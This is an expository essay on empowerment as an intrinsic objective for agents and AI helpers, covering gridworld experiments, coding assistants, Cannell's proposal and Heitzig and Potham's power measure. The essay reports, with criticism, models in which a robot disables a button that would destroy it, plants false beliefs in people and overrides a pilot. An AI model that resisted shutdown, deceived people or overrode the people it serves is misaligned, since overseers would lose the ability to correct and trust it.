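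In another grid, the shortest route to the goal ran through a narrow tunnel, where the agent would have few options. With µ at 0.03, the agent stopped at the entrance. At 0.04 it stopped one square inside, and at 0.17 it went through and reached the goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest that an agent that stops avoids committing fully to its goal in case a new one appears. But if it never moves on, it fails at its task. The designer therefore has to choose µ as well as the goal, and a poor choice of µ can keep the agent from reaching the goal.

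The caution might be worthwhile if goals often change. In a larger grid, the agent took a longer route around a tunnel, while an optimal agent went through it. The goal moved to a random square after five to eight steps. Over 10,000 simulations, the cautious agent did no worse than the optimal one at reaching the new goal, and perhaps slightly better. However, Catenacci Volpi and Polani counted rewards only from the moment the goal moved, so the comparison leaves out the reward the agent would have lost by taking the detour if the goal had stayed where it was.

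Empowerment can also help an agent choose between goals that a designer has supplied. In a fourth grid, reaching one goal meant crossing a square with an extra penalty, and reaching the other meant crossing squares where the agent often slipped. With µ at 10.2 the agent risked slipping, and with µ at 6.7 it accepted the penalty to keep more control. In both cases it started on a route that served both goals and left it only when it had to.

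### Goals as preferred observations

Active inference, a framework from theoretical neurobiology, represents goals differently. An agent has beliefs about the hidden state of the world, and it also has prior preferences, a probability distribution that gives high probability to the observations it wants. It chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy, which one can write as

G = −E[log p(o)] − expected information gain

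where p(o) is the probability that the prior preferences give to observation o. If an agent gives cheese a probability of 0.8 and an electric shock 0.2, the first term is 0.32 bits for cheese and 2.32 bits for a shock, so the agent tries to get cheese. The second term favours actions that reduce its uncertainty about the world.

The paper *Active Inference* uses a small maze to connect this framework to empowerment. One side of the maze has cheese and the other has a shock, and the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. An agent that enters either side is trapped there and keeps getting the same observation whatever it does.

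At the start, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. Going left and going right each lead to cheese half the time and a shock half the time, so only visiting the cue has a distinguishable result. After visiting the cue, the agent can predict three different results, so it has log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Inside a trap it has 0 bits. An agent that minimizes expected free energy visits the cue first because of what it will learn there, and so raises its empowerment without having that as an objective.

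The agent then goes to the cheese and loses all its empowerment. It does this because of a preference for cheese that the researchers set by hand. They also set its beliefs to match the maze, so the example illustrates how exploration can increase control but doesn't show that it generally does.

The paper's more useful suggestion for the choice of tasks is to exclude irrelevant outcomes by calculating empowerment only over the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about. Without this restriction, the agent in the standard software version of the maze observes its position as well as any cheese or shock. Every action then has a distinguishable result from the start, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent knows where the cheese is. With the restriction, if an agent in the library cares about books but not lighting, its empowerment is 3 bits with or without the light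 switch. This answers the complaint about trivial differences, but only for an agent that already has preferences.

### Increasing another person's options

People usually have preferences of their own, so a designer can try to leave goals out of the machine. In the formula for empowerment, A then stands for the person's actions and S′ for what results from them. The machine acts to increase the capacity of the channel from A to S′, and the person decides how to use it.

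In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) built a helper on this principle. They added the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to the helper's ordinary reward. In their first experiment, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a gridworld. The helper could move the blocks but not see the person's goal. It sampled 1,000 possible futures and counted the distinct final arrangements of person and blocks.

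Du and colleagues compared this helper with others that tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. The table gives the percentage of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in the successful trials.

| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |
| Considers two goals, including the right one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
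| Considers two goals, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Considers every square as a goal | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Increases the person's empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |

Increasing someone's options is a good substitute for knowing what they want, though it works less well. The helpers that inferred goals sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted to reach. The person then waited next to it, which gave the helper no new evidence, and neither made any more progress. The empowerment helper avoided this because it did not act on a guess about the person's goal. But when a helper had a short list that included the right goal, the person trapped in the centre reached the goal in about half as many steps.

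Later work made the idea practical for larger problems. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues, 2024) used a modified measure, effective empowerment, which a program can learn from examples by comparing outcomes that followed an action with outcomes that did not. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest computer code.

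Such assistants often begin with useful code and continue into a part where they have guessed the programmer's intention wrongly. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the routine parts and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make. They took programs that people had written, cut each at a random point, and used an existing language model to estimate how predictable the next piece was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest continuation that satisfied

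−log₂ π(continuation | text so far) < η

where π is the probability that the existing model gives to the continuation and η is a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 bits, so the probability has to stay above 0.25. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the first three together have a probability of 0.65, but adding the fourth reduces it to 0.19. The assistant learns to write three words and stop.

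In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred this assistant to a baseline 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In a separate test, a language model played the programmer and attempted difficult coding questions. On average, its success rate with this assistant was nearly three times its rate with one that had ordinary training on examples (192% higher).

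These are good results for an assistant that never asks what the programmer wants, although 18 people is a small sample. They are less direct evidence about empowerment, because the method doesn't calculate channel capacity. Ellis and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, their estimate is an approximate upper bound on the empowerment of a piece of text. A predictable line can also be the one a programmer most wants to write differently. The programmers in these tests, human and simulated, already had something to program, so the tests don't show whether empowerment can choose the task.

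### Cannell's proposal

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) proposed that highly capable AI systems should maximize humanity's empowerment. He argued that a safe system doesn't need a detailed model of human values because of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same things first, such as knowledge, wealth and survival. If so, a system that pursues these things for people will serve their long-term values, whatever those are. An altruistic system could work in almost the same way as a selfish one, but it would calculate other people's empowerment instead of its own.

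Cannell also argues that the human values that differ most from empowerment are those most likely to change, so building them into a powerful system could be disastrous. One commenter replied that these values also determine what kind of future people end up with. This seems right, because instrumental convergence applies most to the early parts of plans. Two people who both begin by seeking wealth and good health may want to use them to create very different worlds.

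Cannell accepts that empowerment leaves out short-term values, which is why his title includes "almost", and he suggests that AI systems should learn these values from people. His critics also doubt that a system that maximizes someone's options would respect that person's choices, even if it let them spend their money. It might, for example, make them hungrier for power. Cannell answers that a very capable system could produce wealth more effectively than a brainwashed human could. That is a reason to expect little brainwashing while it is inefficient, but not an objection to it in principle. He adds that any changes the system made to people's minds would probably be in their long-term interest.

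People also sometimes choose to have fewer options. One commenter mentioned environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. Another asked what the system would do if, after centuries of good life, she decided to die. Cannell replied that a system concerned only with her empowerment would never want her to give up. He defended this by arguing that most suicidal people would choose an end to their suffering over death if they could. That argument does not apply to the protesters, who may be content and want to stay tied up.

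In an experiment by Du and colleagues, people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of an automatic copilot, and they succeeded more often when the copilot took their empowerment into account. But giving empowerment too much weight made the copilot override the pilot and hover, as a commenter on Cannell's post pointed out. Cannell attributes this to the game being so short. He argues that landing safely would be most empowering if the craft could run out of fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead.

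He may be right about the spacecraft. An experiment he cites, by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, also shows how much depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead the assistant plans. Their assistant had to help another agent without knowing that the agent's reward lay at the end of a tunnel. When the assistant planned far enough ahead, it got out of the way. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the agent from entering the tunnel because there were so few options inside. Someone has to choose a horizon long enough for the assistant to let people do what they want.

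Cannell's proposal also needs a way to combine the empowerment of different people. If two people want the only key to a storeroom, a helper that maximizes the first person's empowerment will give that person the key, even if this leaves the second person with nothing to do. Maximizing the sum of their empowerment in bits would not necessarily prevent this.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

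Heitzig and Potham propose an objective for AI systems that covers several people and measures their ability to attain goals instead of channel capacity. They define a goal as a set of states in which the person would count it as achieved. They derive their measure of individual power, I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ, from seven axioms.

Besides neutrality between goals, Heitzig and Potham require a measure of power to satisfy three axioms. Power must rise continuously with the attainability of each goal. If a goal is equally attainable in two states, it must not affect which state gives the person more power (independence). Adding a goal that the person cannot attain must leave power unchanged. They prove that any measure that satisfies all four axioms has the form F(Σ f(C_g)), where C_g is the attainability of goal g, and F and f are increasing functions.

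Two further axioms together make f proportional to C_g^ζ, with ζ above 1. The first requires power to increase when attainability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so f must curve upwards. The second requires that discounting all goals equally for delay not change which of two states gives more power.

The last axiom is additivity. Suppose a person acts in two worlds that do not affect each other, and each overall goal combines one goal from each world. The person's power should then be the sum of their power in the two worlds. The probability of attaining both goals is the product of the separate probabilities, so the two worlds' sums of C_g^ζ multiply. F has to turn this product into a sum, as a logarithm does.

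When every goal is either certain or impossible, this measure equals log₂ k for k reachable outcomes, as empowerment does. The two measures differ when people or actions are unreliable. Of the two lamp switches compared earlier, channel capacity is higher for the one that turns the lamp on only half the time, although the other is more likely to give the agent what it wants. With ζ at 2, the value Heitzig and Potham recommend, and no discount for delay, their measure is higher for the more reliable switch, at 0.36 bits compared with 0.32. But the axioms allow any ζ above 1, and with ζ at 3 the less reliable switch would score higher, as it does on channel capacity.

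Their measure also depends on how people behave. Suppose a person is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the item they want from a menu as any other particular item. With six items, they get what they want 60% of the time and have about 1.09 bits of power. With 100 items, they get it only 7% of the time, and their power falls to about −1.05 bits. Channel capacity would rise from 2.58 bits to 6.64, because it doesn't account for the person's mistakes. For similar reasons, a robot that followed Heitzig and Potham's objective would sometimes ask for confirmation. In one of their examples, where the person makes a mistake 10% of the time, the robot asks once before obeying.

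To combine the power of different people, they use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h)

where I_h is the power of person h and ξ is a positive number that sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ at 1, two people with 3 bits each give a total of 2 bits. If one has 6 bits and the other none, the total is slightly below zero. Under this rule, a helper would not take away one person's last bit just to give another person, who also had 1 bit, any amount of extra power. Larger values of ξ protect each person against gains to more people. With ξ at 3, for instance, no gain to seven such people could make up for the loss.

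So far these are mathematical results about very simple situations, and Heitzig and Potham leave experiments to a later paper. Some of the behaviour they predict would limit people's choices. In one model, a robot usually lets a person pause it, unless the person would do so too often or lose too much help. But it usually disables a button that would destroy it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive the person of its help. They also say a robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people attain their goals. The person chooses the goals, but the robot can overrule a choice that would reduce the person's power.

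Someone must also specify the set of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that the measure can be distorted if the set divides some goals more finely than others. If the set includes taking each of the eight books and taking each of the eight weapons in any of four colours, the armoury offers 32 goals and the library only eight, so the armoury scores 5 bits and the library 3. They suggest making every state a goal, but the number of goals then depends on how the modeller divides up the states. They also suggest weighting goals by how likely the person is to have them, and updating the weights as evidence arrives. Doing so would make the helper more like one that infers what people want.

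### When the chooser is someone else

Leaving the choice of task to a person answers much of the objection when the helper can add options without removing any. For example, a helper that can unlock both the library and the armoury should unlock both and let the person choose, so it does not need to know what the person wants to do.

But suppose the helper has time to unlock only one door. The rooms tie at 3 bits each, and the helper's choice now determines what the person can do. The helper could ask the person, or infer their goal from what they have been doing, but both methods use information that the person's empowerment does not contain. An agent on its own, such as the honey badger, has nobody to ask, so it needs goals from its designer or from the way its world is modelled.

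## Whether the choice of state spaces already contains the choice of tasks

Ringstrom and Schrater's agent derives its tasks from the affordance function, but someone must first decide which state spaces that function connects. The honey badger's model includes a space for hydration and a digit for the key, but leaves out the colour of the flowers. If other spaces would have produced other tasks, whoever chose the spaces may also have chosen the tasks.

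### The switches and the workshop

Suppose an agent can go to a panel of five light switches, which it can set in any pattern, or to a workshop, where it can make any one of eight tools. Every attempt succeeds. If the model records each switch separately, the panel offers 2⁵ = 32 outcomes, or 5 bits of empowerment, and the workshop offers 3 bits. If the model records only whether any light is on, the panel offers two outcomes, or 1 bit, and the workshop still offers 3. The agent therefore goes to the panel under the first description and to the workshop under the second, although its abilities and the lights' wiring are the same. The table adds two more descriptions.

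| What the model records | Panel | Workshop | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each switch, and which tool | 5 bits | 3 bits | Panel |
| How many lights are on, and which tool | 2.58 bits | 3 bits | Workshop |
| Whether any light is on, and which tool | 1 bit | 3 bits | Workshop |
| Each switch, which tool, and which of five colours the agent paints it | 5 bits | 5.32 bits | Workshop |

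Merging outcomes never raises empowerment. If f(S′) is a coarser description of the result, then

I(A; f(S′) | s) ≤ I(A; S′ | s)

for every distribution over actions, because a summary of the result can't reveal more about the action than the result itself does. A modeller can lower the empowerment of any place to 0 bits by treating all its outcomes as one. So if two places each offer at least two outcomes, there is a description that puts either of them ahead.

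Splitting outcomes raises empowerment only if the agent controls the difference. If the tools came out in one of five colours at random, recording the colour would leave the workshop's empowerment at 3 bits. What the agent can control therefore sets an upper limit on a place's empowerment. But a model would reach that limit only if it recorded every difference the agent could control, down to the angle at which the agent left each tool on the bench. Heitzig and Potham's warning about dividing some goals more finely than others applies to state spaces too.

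The description also affects which tasks exist. If the model has no state space for the lights, operating a switch changes nothing in the model, so Ringstrom and Schrater's procedure doesn't list it as a task.

An agent with the detailed model may also never leave the panel, since moving to the workshop would reduce its empowerment by 2 bits. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same tendency in agents rewarded for empowerment, which can stay in a fairly small area if it lets them switch between many states.

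### Clocks and horizons

Empowerment over the goal kernel counts the time at which a plan ends as part of its outcome. For any distribution over sequences of skills,

I(O; S′, T′ | s) = I(O; S′ | s) + I(O; T′ | S′, s)

and the last term is never negative, so including the time can only raise empowerment. Suppose the agent can finish each of the eight tools at any of five times, depending on what it does first, but can finish setting the switches at only one time. The workshop then offers 40 outcomes, or 5.32 bits, and overtakes the panel without any change in the tools. If the model measures time in hours and all five times fall within the same hour, the workshop drops back to 3 bits.

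An agent can use arrival times to predict how thirsty it will be without counting those times as part of the outcome. Ringstrom and Schrater also define a version of their kernel without arrival times, for objectives that don't depend on them, so the theory allows either choice.

The horizon is also a choice, and a longer one can favour the workshop. If the agent can use each tool to make any of eight further things, the workshop leads to 64 outcomes, or 6 bits, after the second stage. The panel still offers 5 bits however far ahead the agent looks, because its switches have only 32 patterns.

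In his doctoral thesis, *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, Anthony (2017) says that the appropriate horizon is difficult to know in advance, even for someone who knows the agent's body and the dynamics of its world. He suggests that an animal's cognitive abilities may give it a natural horizon, and that the horizon must adapt to the task the animal is carrying out. That may well be true of animals, but if the right horizon depends on the task, an agent can't use the horizon to choose a task.

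### Facts about the body and the world

Defenders of the approach can reply that a state space describes causal facts, whereas a reward function expresses somebody's wishes. Jung and colleagues stress that the transition probabilities fully specify empowerment. Drinking restores the badger's water and the key opens the door, whatever anybody wants. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the approximation it calculates using its own model, which can be wrong. If the badger's map shows a lake that has dried up, the badger can go there and discover the mistake, but no evidence could refute a designer's decision to award 10 points for a key, because that decision isn't a prediction.

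Separate spaces also make the model easier to revise. Ringstrom and Schrater point out that an agent may discover new systems it can control, and then needs to update only the affected kernels. A value function over the whole combined space may need recalculating whenever the reward or the model changes. Separate spaces also don't require anyone to compare the worth of different things. For example, a designer can include spaces for water and money without saying how much water is worth a dollar.

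These are real advantages, and evidence can sometimes show what a model should include. A dehydrated badger can't walk, so a model without hydration will make wrong predictions about the badger's position. The model that records only whether any light is on fails the same test, because it can't predict whether turning off one switch will leave the room dark. A defender could therefore require a model to include every variable needed to predict the ones already in it.

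This would rule out many arbitrary descriptions, but it needs a set of variables to start from. A model without the lights and a model with all five switches both predict the tools well, so both pass the test, but the panel has 0 bits in the first and 5 bits in the second. Evidence can show that a description is incomplete for its purpose, but someone still has to decide what to describe.

The claim about comparisons of worth is also weaker than it sounds, because such comparisons are implicit in empowerment. Each independent two-way difference the agent controls adds 1 bit of empowerment. If the badger can bring about any of 12 levels of hydration, it gets 3.58 bits in a model that records them all, but 1.58 bits in a model that records only "dry", "adequate" and "full". The number of levels therefore acts much like a weight on hydration, even if the modeller chose it only for convenience.

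A defender could say that a living thing's body supplies the description, so no modeller has to. Anthony argues that evolution fits an animal's body and senses to its surroundings, so that its body can indicate what it should do. Geckos have feet that grip vertical surfaces, and some fish that live in darkness have lost their eyes and developed a sharper chemical sense. An animal's senses plausibly determine which outcomes it treats as different. But natural selection kept those senses because they helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, so the resulting description already favours some tasks over others.

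A robot's designer has to choose its sensors, and one of Anthony's experiments shows how much that choice can contribute to behaviour, even in an empty world. He placed an agent on an endless grid with a sensor that gave the direction back to a central square. With four possible readings and four possible moves, there were 4⁴, or 256, fixed rules for responding to the sensor, and he ran each one for 10 steps from 121 starting squares. Agents that always moved away from the centre divided the grid into four clear quadrants. Under another rule, every agent headed for the south-west, but those that started in the north-east always passed through the centre first, as if it were a subgoal.

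The central square differed from the others only in that the sensor pointed to it. Anthony acknowledges that one can attribute the structure to the sensors and actions he chose, but replies that empowerment can exploit exactly this kind of structure. He may be right, but it also means that a designer can give an agent something like a subgoal by choosing its sensor.

### Values in how possibilities are divided

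Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that people can't completely separate their view of how the world works from what they want, though many accounts of decision-making treat the two as separate. In one of her examples, Masha grew up observing Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks she has to keep meat and dairy apart, but when she plans a meal she still asks which of the two to have. If she asked instead whether she wanted something spicy, she might eat something else. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still holds some of her old values, because they survive in how she divides up her options.

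The rival view is that a state space merely reflects values found elsewhere. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. Suppose that three robots work in the same hedge mazes. One trims the hedges and has to represent their height, one finds the way out and needs only a floor plan, and one removes obstacles and has to know how heavy they are. A designer who has already fixed a robot's goal can choose the state space c with the highest value of

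VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where U(π_c) is the expected utility of the best plan the robot can make with that state space, and C(c) is the cost of computing with it. The goal comes first here, but an observer who saw only the three state spaces could probably guess which robot had which job.

Aronowitz argues that human state spaces have other sources, such as language and habit. In one study she cites, French and German speakers watched films and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. Nobody could predict these key presses from what the viewers currently found rewarding. She concludes that the way people divide possibilities is part of what they value, not just a sign of it. This is more convincing for Masha than for the French speakers,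 since noticing a turn doesn't seem to involve valuing anything. But Masha's case is enough to show that a division of possibilities can carry a value that the person no longer endorses.

This helps the critic on the main point in dispute. If values can lie in a state space, removing the reward function doesn't show that an agent's tasks are free of prior values. The honey badger also looks rather like one of the robots in the hedge maze. Its three binary digits record the honey, the flowers and the key, so an observer could guess much of its task from the state spaces alone.

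The argument also gives Ringstrom and Schrater some support. If dividing up possibilities is part of valuing them, it is reasonable to look for tasks in the structure of the state spaces, and an agent doesn't need a single scale of worth to have values. Aronowitz also describes a way for the environment to change values. In the example, Zaid doesn't care about birds, but he makes so many plans with a brother who does that he begins to divide the world as his brother does. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to start caring about birds. An agent that acquired new state spaces from experience might acquire new tasks in a similar way.

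Aronowitz restricts her argument to agents with limited computing power. In the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, an act is equally desirable however one divides the possibilities. If each of the 32 patterns on the panel is worth 2 units, then "some light is on" is also worth 2 units, and going to the panel has the same value under either description. Jeffrey's agent avoids the problem because it starts with a value for every outcome, which an agent guided by empowerment is supposed not to need.

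### Learning which goals are within reach

An agent that learned its state spaces from experience would depend less on a modeller. In *Hierarchical Empowerment*, Levy, Rammohan and colleagues (2023) developed a method for simulated robots to learn a *goal space*, a region of target states, such as positions on a floor, that they can reliably reach. The robot first practises reaching targets in and near its current goal space. The program then moves, enlarges or shrinks the region to match what the robot can now do, and the robot practises again.

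The method maximizes a lower bound on empowerment, which one can write as

H(Z | s₀) + E[log N(s₀ + Z; Sₙ, σ₀)]

Here Z is the goal, expressed as a change from the starting state s₀, and Sₙ is the state the robot reaches after n actions. N is a bell-shaped probability density centred on Sₙ, with standard deviation σ₀. The first term grows with the size of the goal space, and the second falls as the robot ends up farther from its goals.

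The designer's choice of σ₀ affects which goals the robot learns. Suppose a robot moves along a line, and doubling the length of its goal space would increase its average squared miss by 1 square metre. Doubling the length adds 1 bit to the first term. If σ₀ is 1 metre, the extra misses subtract 0.72 bits, so enlarging the goal space is worthwhile. If σ₀ is half a metre, they subtract 2.89 bits, so it isn't.

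To reach more distant goals, Levy and colleagues stack several levels. The lowest level chooses ordinary actions. Each higher level has its own goal space, and its actions are goals for the level below. If every level made ten choices in a row, four levels could cover 10,000 ordinary actions, although no policy would have to plan more than ten choices.

In experiments, this method learned short-range skills better than an earlier method, and agents with more levels did better than those with fewer. In a navigation test with a simulated ant, a standard four-legged robot, agents with four levels learned skills that covered an area more than 100 times as large as in earlier work.

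This is a substantial advance in learning what is within reach, but the agent learns the position and size of a region in coordinates that the designer supplies. A robot whose goals are all positions would never discover that drinking is a task, however many levels it had. The designer also chooses σ₀, the number of levels and the number of steps, and the method gives every goal in the region the same probability.

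### Learning what to record

In *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025) had an agent learn to summarize its observations while it learned skills. Their method scores a summary by how many distinct skills the agent can carry out if the summary is all it knows about its situation.

A lamp with a push-button shows why this discourages the agent from leaving things out. Pressing the button switches the lamp between on and off. If the agent's summary includes the lamp's state, the agent can choose whether the lamp ends up on or off, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. If the summary omits the lamp, and the lamp is equally likely to start on or off, then it is equally likely to end up on or off whether or not the agent presses the button, so the agent has 0 bits.

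Levy and colleagues prove a general version of this result. No summary of observations can give an agent more empowerment on average than a *sufficient statistic*, which is a summary that keeps everything in an observation that helps predict the next one. In experiments, their agents learned considerably more skills than agents trained with leading alternatives, and other reinforcement-learning programs could make good use of the learned summaries.

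The theorem supports the defenders' claim that there is a principled way to decide what a model should include. But it also implies that an agent that sees all five switches on the panel should track them all. The method would therefore lead the agent to the description with 5 bits at the panel, under which it has the least reason to go to the workshop. The designer still chooses the sensors, the length of the skills and the number of dimensions along which skills can vary. The method also assumes that the agent's current observation contains everything relevant about its past.

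The agent would prefer the workshop only if it ignored some of the differences it can detect. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a form of empowerment with limited bandwidth, partly because of the limits on what an animal can process. Anthony presents it in his thesis. The method restricts the action sequences the agent can choose from, and makes longer sequences by extending those it keeps. A limit of 3 bits would allow the agent to use at most eight patterns on the panel, so the panel would tie with the workshop. With a limit of 4 bits, the panel would be ahead again, so whoever sets the limit can affect where the agent goes.

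Anthony also proposed *strategic affinity*, which measures how similar the possible futures are after two different sequences of actions. An agent can use it to group sequences into strategies. This may be the best answer to the problem of the panel. The agent can always reset the switches, so with a long enough horizon all 32 patterns lead to much the same futures and would presumably count as a single strategy. Making a hammer and making a saw lead to different futures if the agent can build different things with each tool.

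The method works less well when trivial differences are permanent. Suppose the agent has a stone slab instead of the panel and can carve one of 32 meaningless marks on it. It can't erase the mark, so each choice leads to a different set of future states, and the agent would count 32 strategies. Anthony's agents also start with a model of what every action does, and somebody has to decide how far ahead they compare their futures.

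### Control over one's own knowledge

Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, agree that it is a problem for someone else to define the states. An agent that maximizes control over states defined by someone else may adapt to the peculiarities of that definition. They suggest that it should instead maximize control over its own store of knowledge. In the video game *Minecraft*, an agent that maximizes ordinary empowerment might build a fortress that suits the surrounding forest. An agent that maximizes control over its knowledge would learn about materials and building techniques, which would still be useful in a desert.

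They call the new measure *representational empowerment*:

RepEmp(Z) = max I(Z′; ω | Z)

Z is the agent's library of knowledge, ω is a sequence of operations on it, and Z′ is the resulting library. The measure is high if the agent can reliably turn its library into many different ones. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that learns to play melodies and whose library contains small programs, such as one that raises the pitch and another that lowers it. The agent might notice that both are special cases of a program that moves the pitch in a given direction, or combine a program for arpeggios with one for repetition.

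This proposal has a worked example but has not yet been tested experimentally. It also leaves much to the designer. Zhou and colleagues suggest writing the knowledge as programs and list possible operations on them, such as combining two programs or changing a parameter. The designer must also decide how many operations the agent considers. The difficulty about descriptions returns too, because two versions of a program that differ only in a trivial setting could count as different outcomes.

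The tasks also come from outside the agent, which is given a series of melodies to reproduce and a reward for matching them. It considers keeping a new program because that program was useful in one of these tasks. Representational empowerment measures how well prepared the agent is for whatever melody comes next, so it doesn't determine which melody the agent should play.

### Control and adaptation

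An agent that revises its state spaces has to let its observations affect its actions. David Abel and his collaborators call this capacity *plasticity*. According to Hadi's seminar write-up, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, they define it as the information that flows from an agent's observations to its later actions. Empowerment is the information that flows from its actions to its later observations. In Abel's example, a violinist in a jam session has empowerment to the extent that her playing influences the other musicians, and plasticity to the extent that she responds to their playing.

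Abel and his collaborators proved that the two quantities limit each other:

empowerment + plasticity ≤ m

The bound m depends on how many actions and observations are possible and on the periods over which one measures them. The bound follows from a result in information theory that the information two parties exchange is the sum of the flows in each direction. If m is 10 bits, an agent with 2 bits of empowerment and 3 of plasticity can increase both, but an agent with 8 and 2 can increase one only by giving up some of the other.

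These quantities measure what a particular agent does, so this empowerment differs from the maximum over all possible ways of acting. Even so, the result matters for the defenders' claim that an agent can revise its state spaces in the light of evidence. An agent close to the bound that tried only to increase its control would become less responsive to evidence, including evidence that its model was wrong. Far from the bound there is no such conflict. The theorem doesn't determine how an agent should balance control and responsiveness, and it takes the sets of actions and observations as given. According to Hadi, Abel acknowledged that goals are missing from the theory and said he had no complete account of how to include them.

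In the discussion, the psychologist Alison Gopnik suggested that children seek gains in empowerment rather than a high level of it. Once they have mastered a busy box, a toy covered in things to press and turn, they get bored and move on. Such a child would soon leave the panel of switches, having gained by learning what they do. An agent that follows Ringstrom and Schrater's rule might not leave, because it calculates its gain from where a plan leads. Even when it has nothing left to learn about the switches, its empowerment is still 5 bits at the panel and 3 in the workshop.

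## Whether gaining options can tell an agent when to use them

Even an agent with an undisputed model of its world has to decide when to use its options. Under Ringstrom and Schrater's selection rule, the honey badger has a reason to drink and to fetch a key, because it can do more afterwards. But people usually want options so that they can use some of them, and using one often means losing others, as when opening a bottle of wine tonight removes the option of opening it later.

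### What the gains add up to

The rule subtracts the same present empowerment from every plan's result, so ranking plans by gain is the same as ranking them by the empowerment they lead to. The route matters only if it affects the agent's later options. One commenter on Cannell's proposal for empowering humanity said that power is much sweeter when you have earned it, just as scraping through a nearly impossible video game challenge feels better than winning with a bonus that makes you invincible. An agent that followed the rule would have no preference between earning power and being given it if both left it with the same options.

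Over a sequence of plans, the gains add up to final minus initial empowerment as long as the agent's model stays the same, so the levels in between don't matter here either. An agent that rises from 2 bits to 5 and falls back to 2 has a total gain of zero, as does one that stayed at 2. Ringstrom and Schrater accept something like this when they say that the gain accumulates in the structure and state of the agent, not in a value function.

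### The comparison with reward shaping

Reinforcement-learning researchers know this structure from *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds extra rewards to help an agent learn. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the danger with a bicycle that loses 1 unit of reward per step and earns 100 at its goal. If a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 units and a step back loses 1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than arriving. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, whose simulated bicycle drove in circles around its starting point when they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away.

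Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ should have the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the *potential*, assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. On the bicycle, a step back would then cost an extra 3 units and cancel the bonus for the step forward. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policies with such a bonus are exactly the best policies without it. The bonus lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. They also proved that other kinds of bonus can lead to worse policies unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

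Empowerment gain has this form, with empowerment as the potential and no discount. Without a discount, the theorem also requires that the agent is certain to reach an absorbing state where the potential is zero. An agent that is certain to die meets both conditions, since death is absorbing and leaves it with 0 bits of empowerment. Its total gain over a whole life therefore cannot change which life is best, and if it has no other reward, all its possible lives tie.

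Ringstrom and Schrater's agent can still choose because it compares plans that end before it dies. Suppose someone has 3 bits of empowerment, one of which depends on an unused concert ticket that never expires. Going to a concert has a gain of −1 bit and staying at home has a gain of zero, so the rule favours staying at home. Over a lifetime, using the ticket makes no difference to the total, because the concertgoer loses 1 bit now and 2 at death, while the person who keeps the ticket loses all 3 at death.

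If the concert also brings half a unit of reward, and a designer counts each bit as one unit, going is better over a lifetime, at −2.5 against −3 for staying at home. But in a comparison that stops after the concert, staying at home is better, at 0 against −0.5, because the comparison includes the loss from using the ticket but not the eventual loss of an unused one.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the shaping theorem to intrinsic rewards in episodes of limited length. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that the conversion subtracts all the intrinsic reward the agent has accumulated at the last step of an episode. An agent tends to hold on to its options when its final level of empowerment counts. If a designer cancelled that level by making the same subtraction at the end of each plan, the agent would no longer have a reason to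 keep the ticket, but it would have no reason to use it either unless it got some other reward from the concert.

Discounting the gains would not avoid this. Suppose each successive gain counts half as much as the one before. An agent that goes from 2 bits to 3 and then dies gains 1 bit and loses 3, but the loss counts half, so its total is 1 − 1.5, or −0.5. An agent that stays at 2 bits and then dies gets −1. With discounting, an agent prefers lives in which it has many options early, whether or not it uses them.

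### Keys, ceilings and a bottle of wine

An agent has enough water to fetch only one of two keys. Each key opens a room where the agent can play any one of eight recordings. One room has string quartets and the other has car alarms. Most people would prefer the quartets, but both plans lead to 3 bits of empowerment, so an agent that only maximizes empowerment could pick a key at random. As with the library and the armoury, a longer horizon would break the tie only if the recordings led to different numbers of options later.

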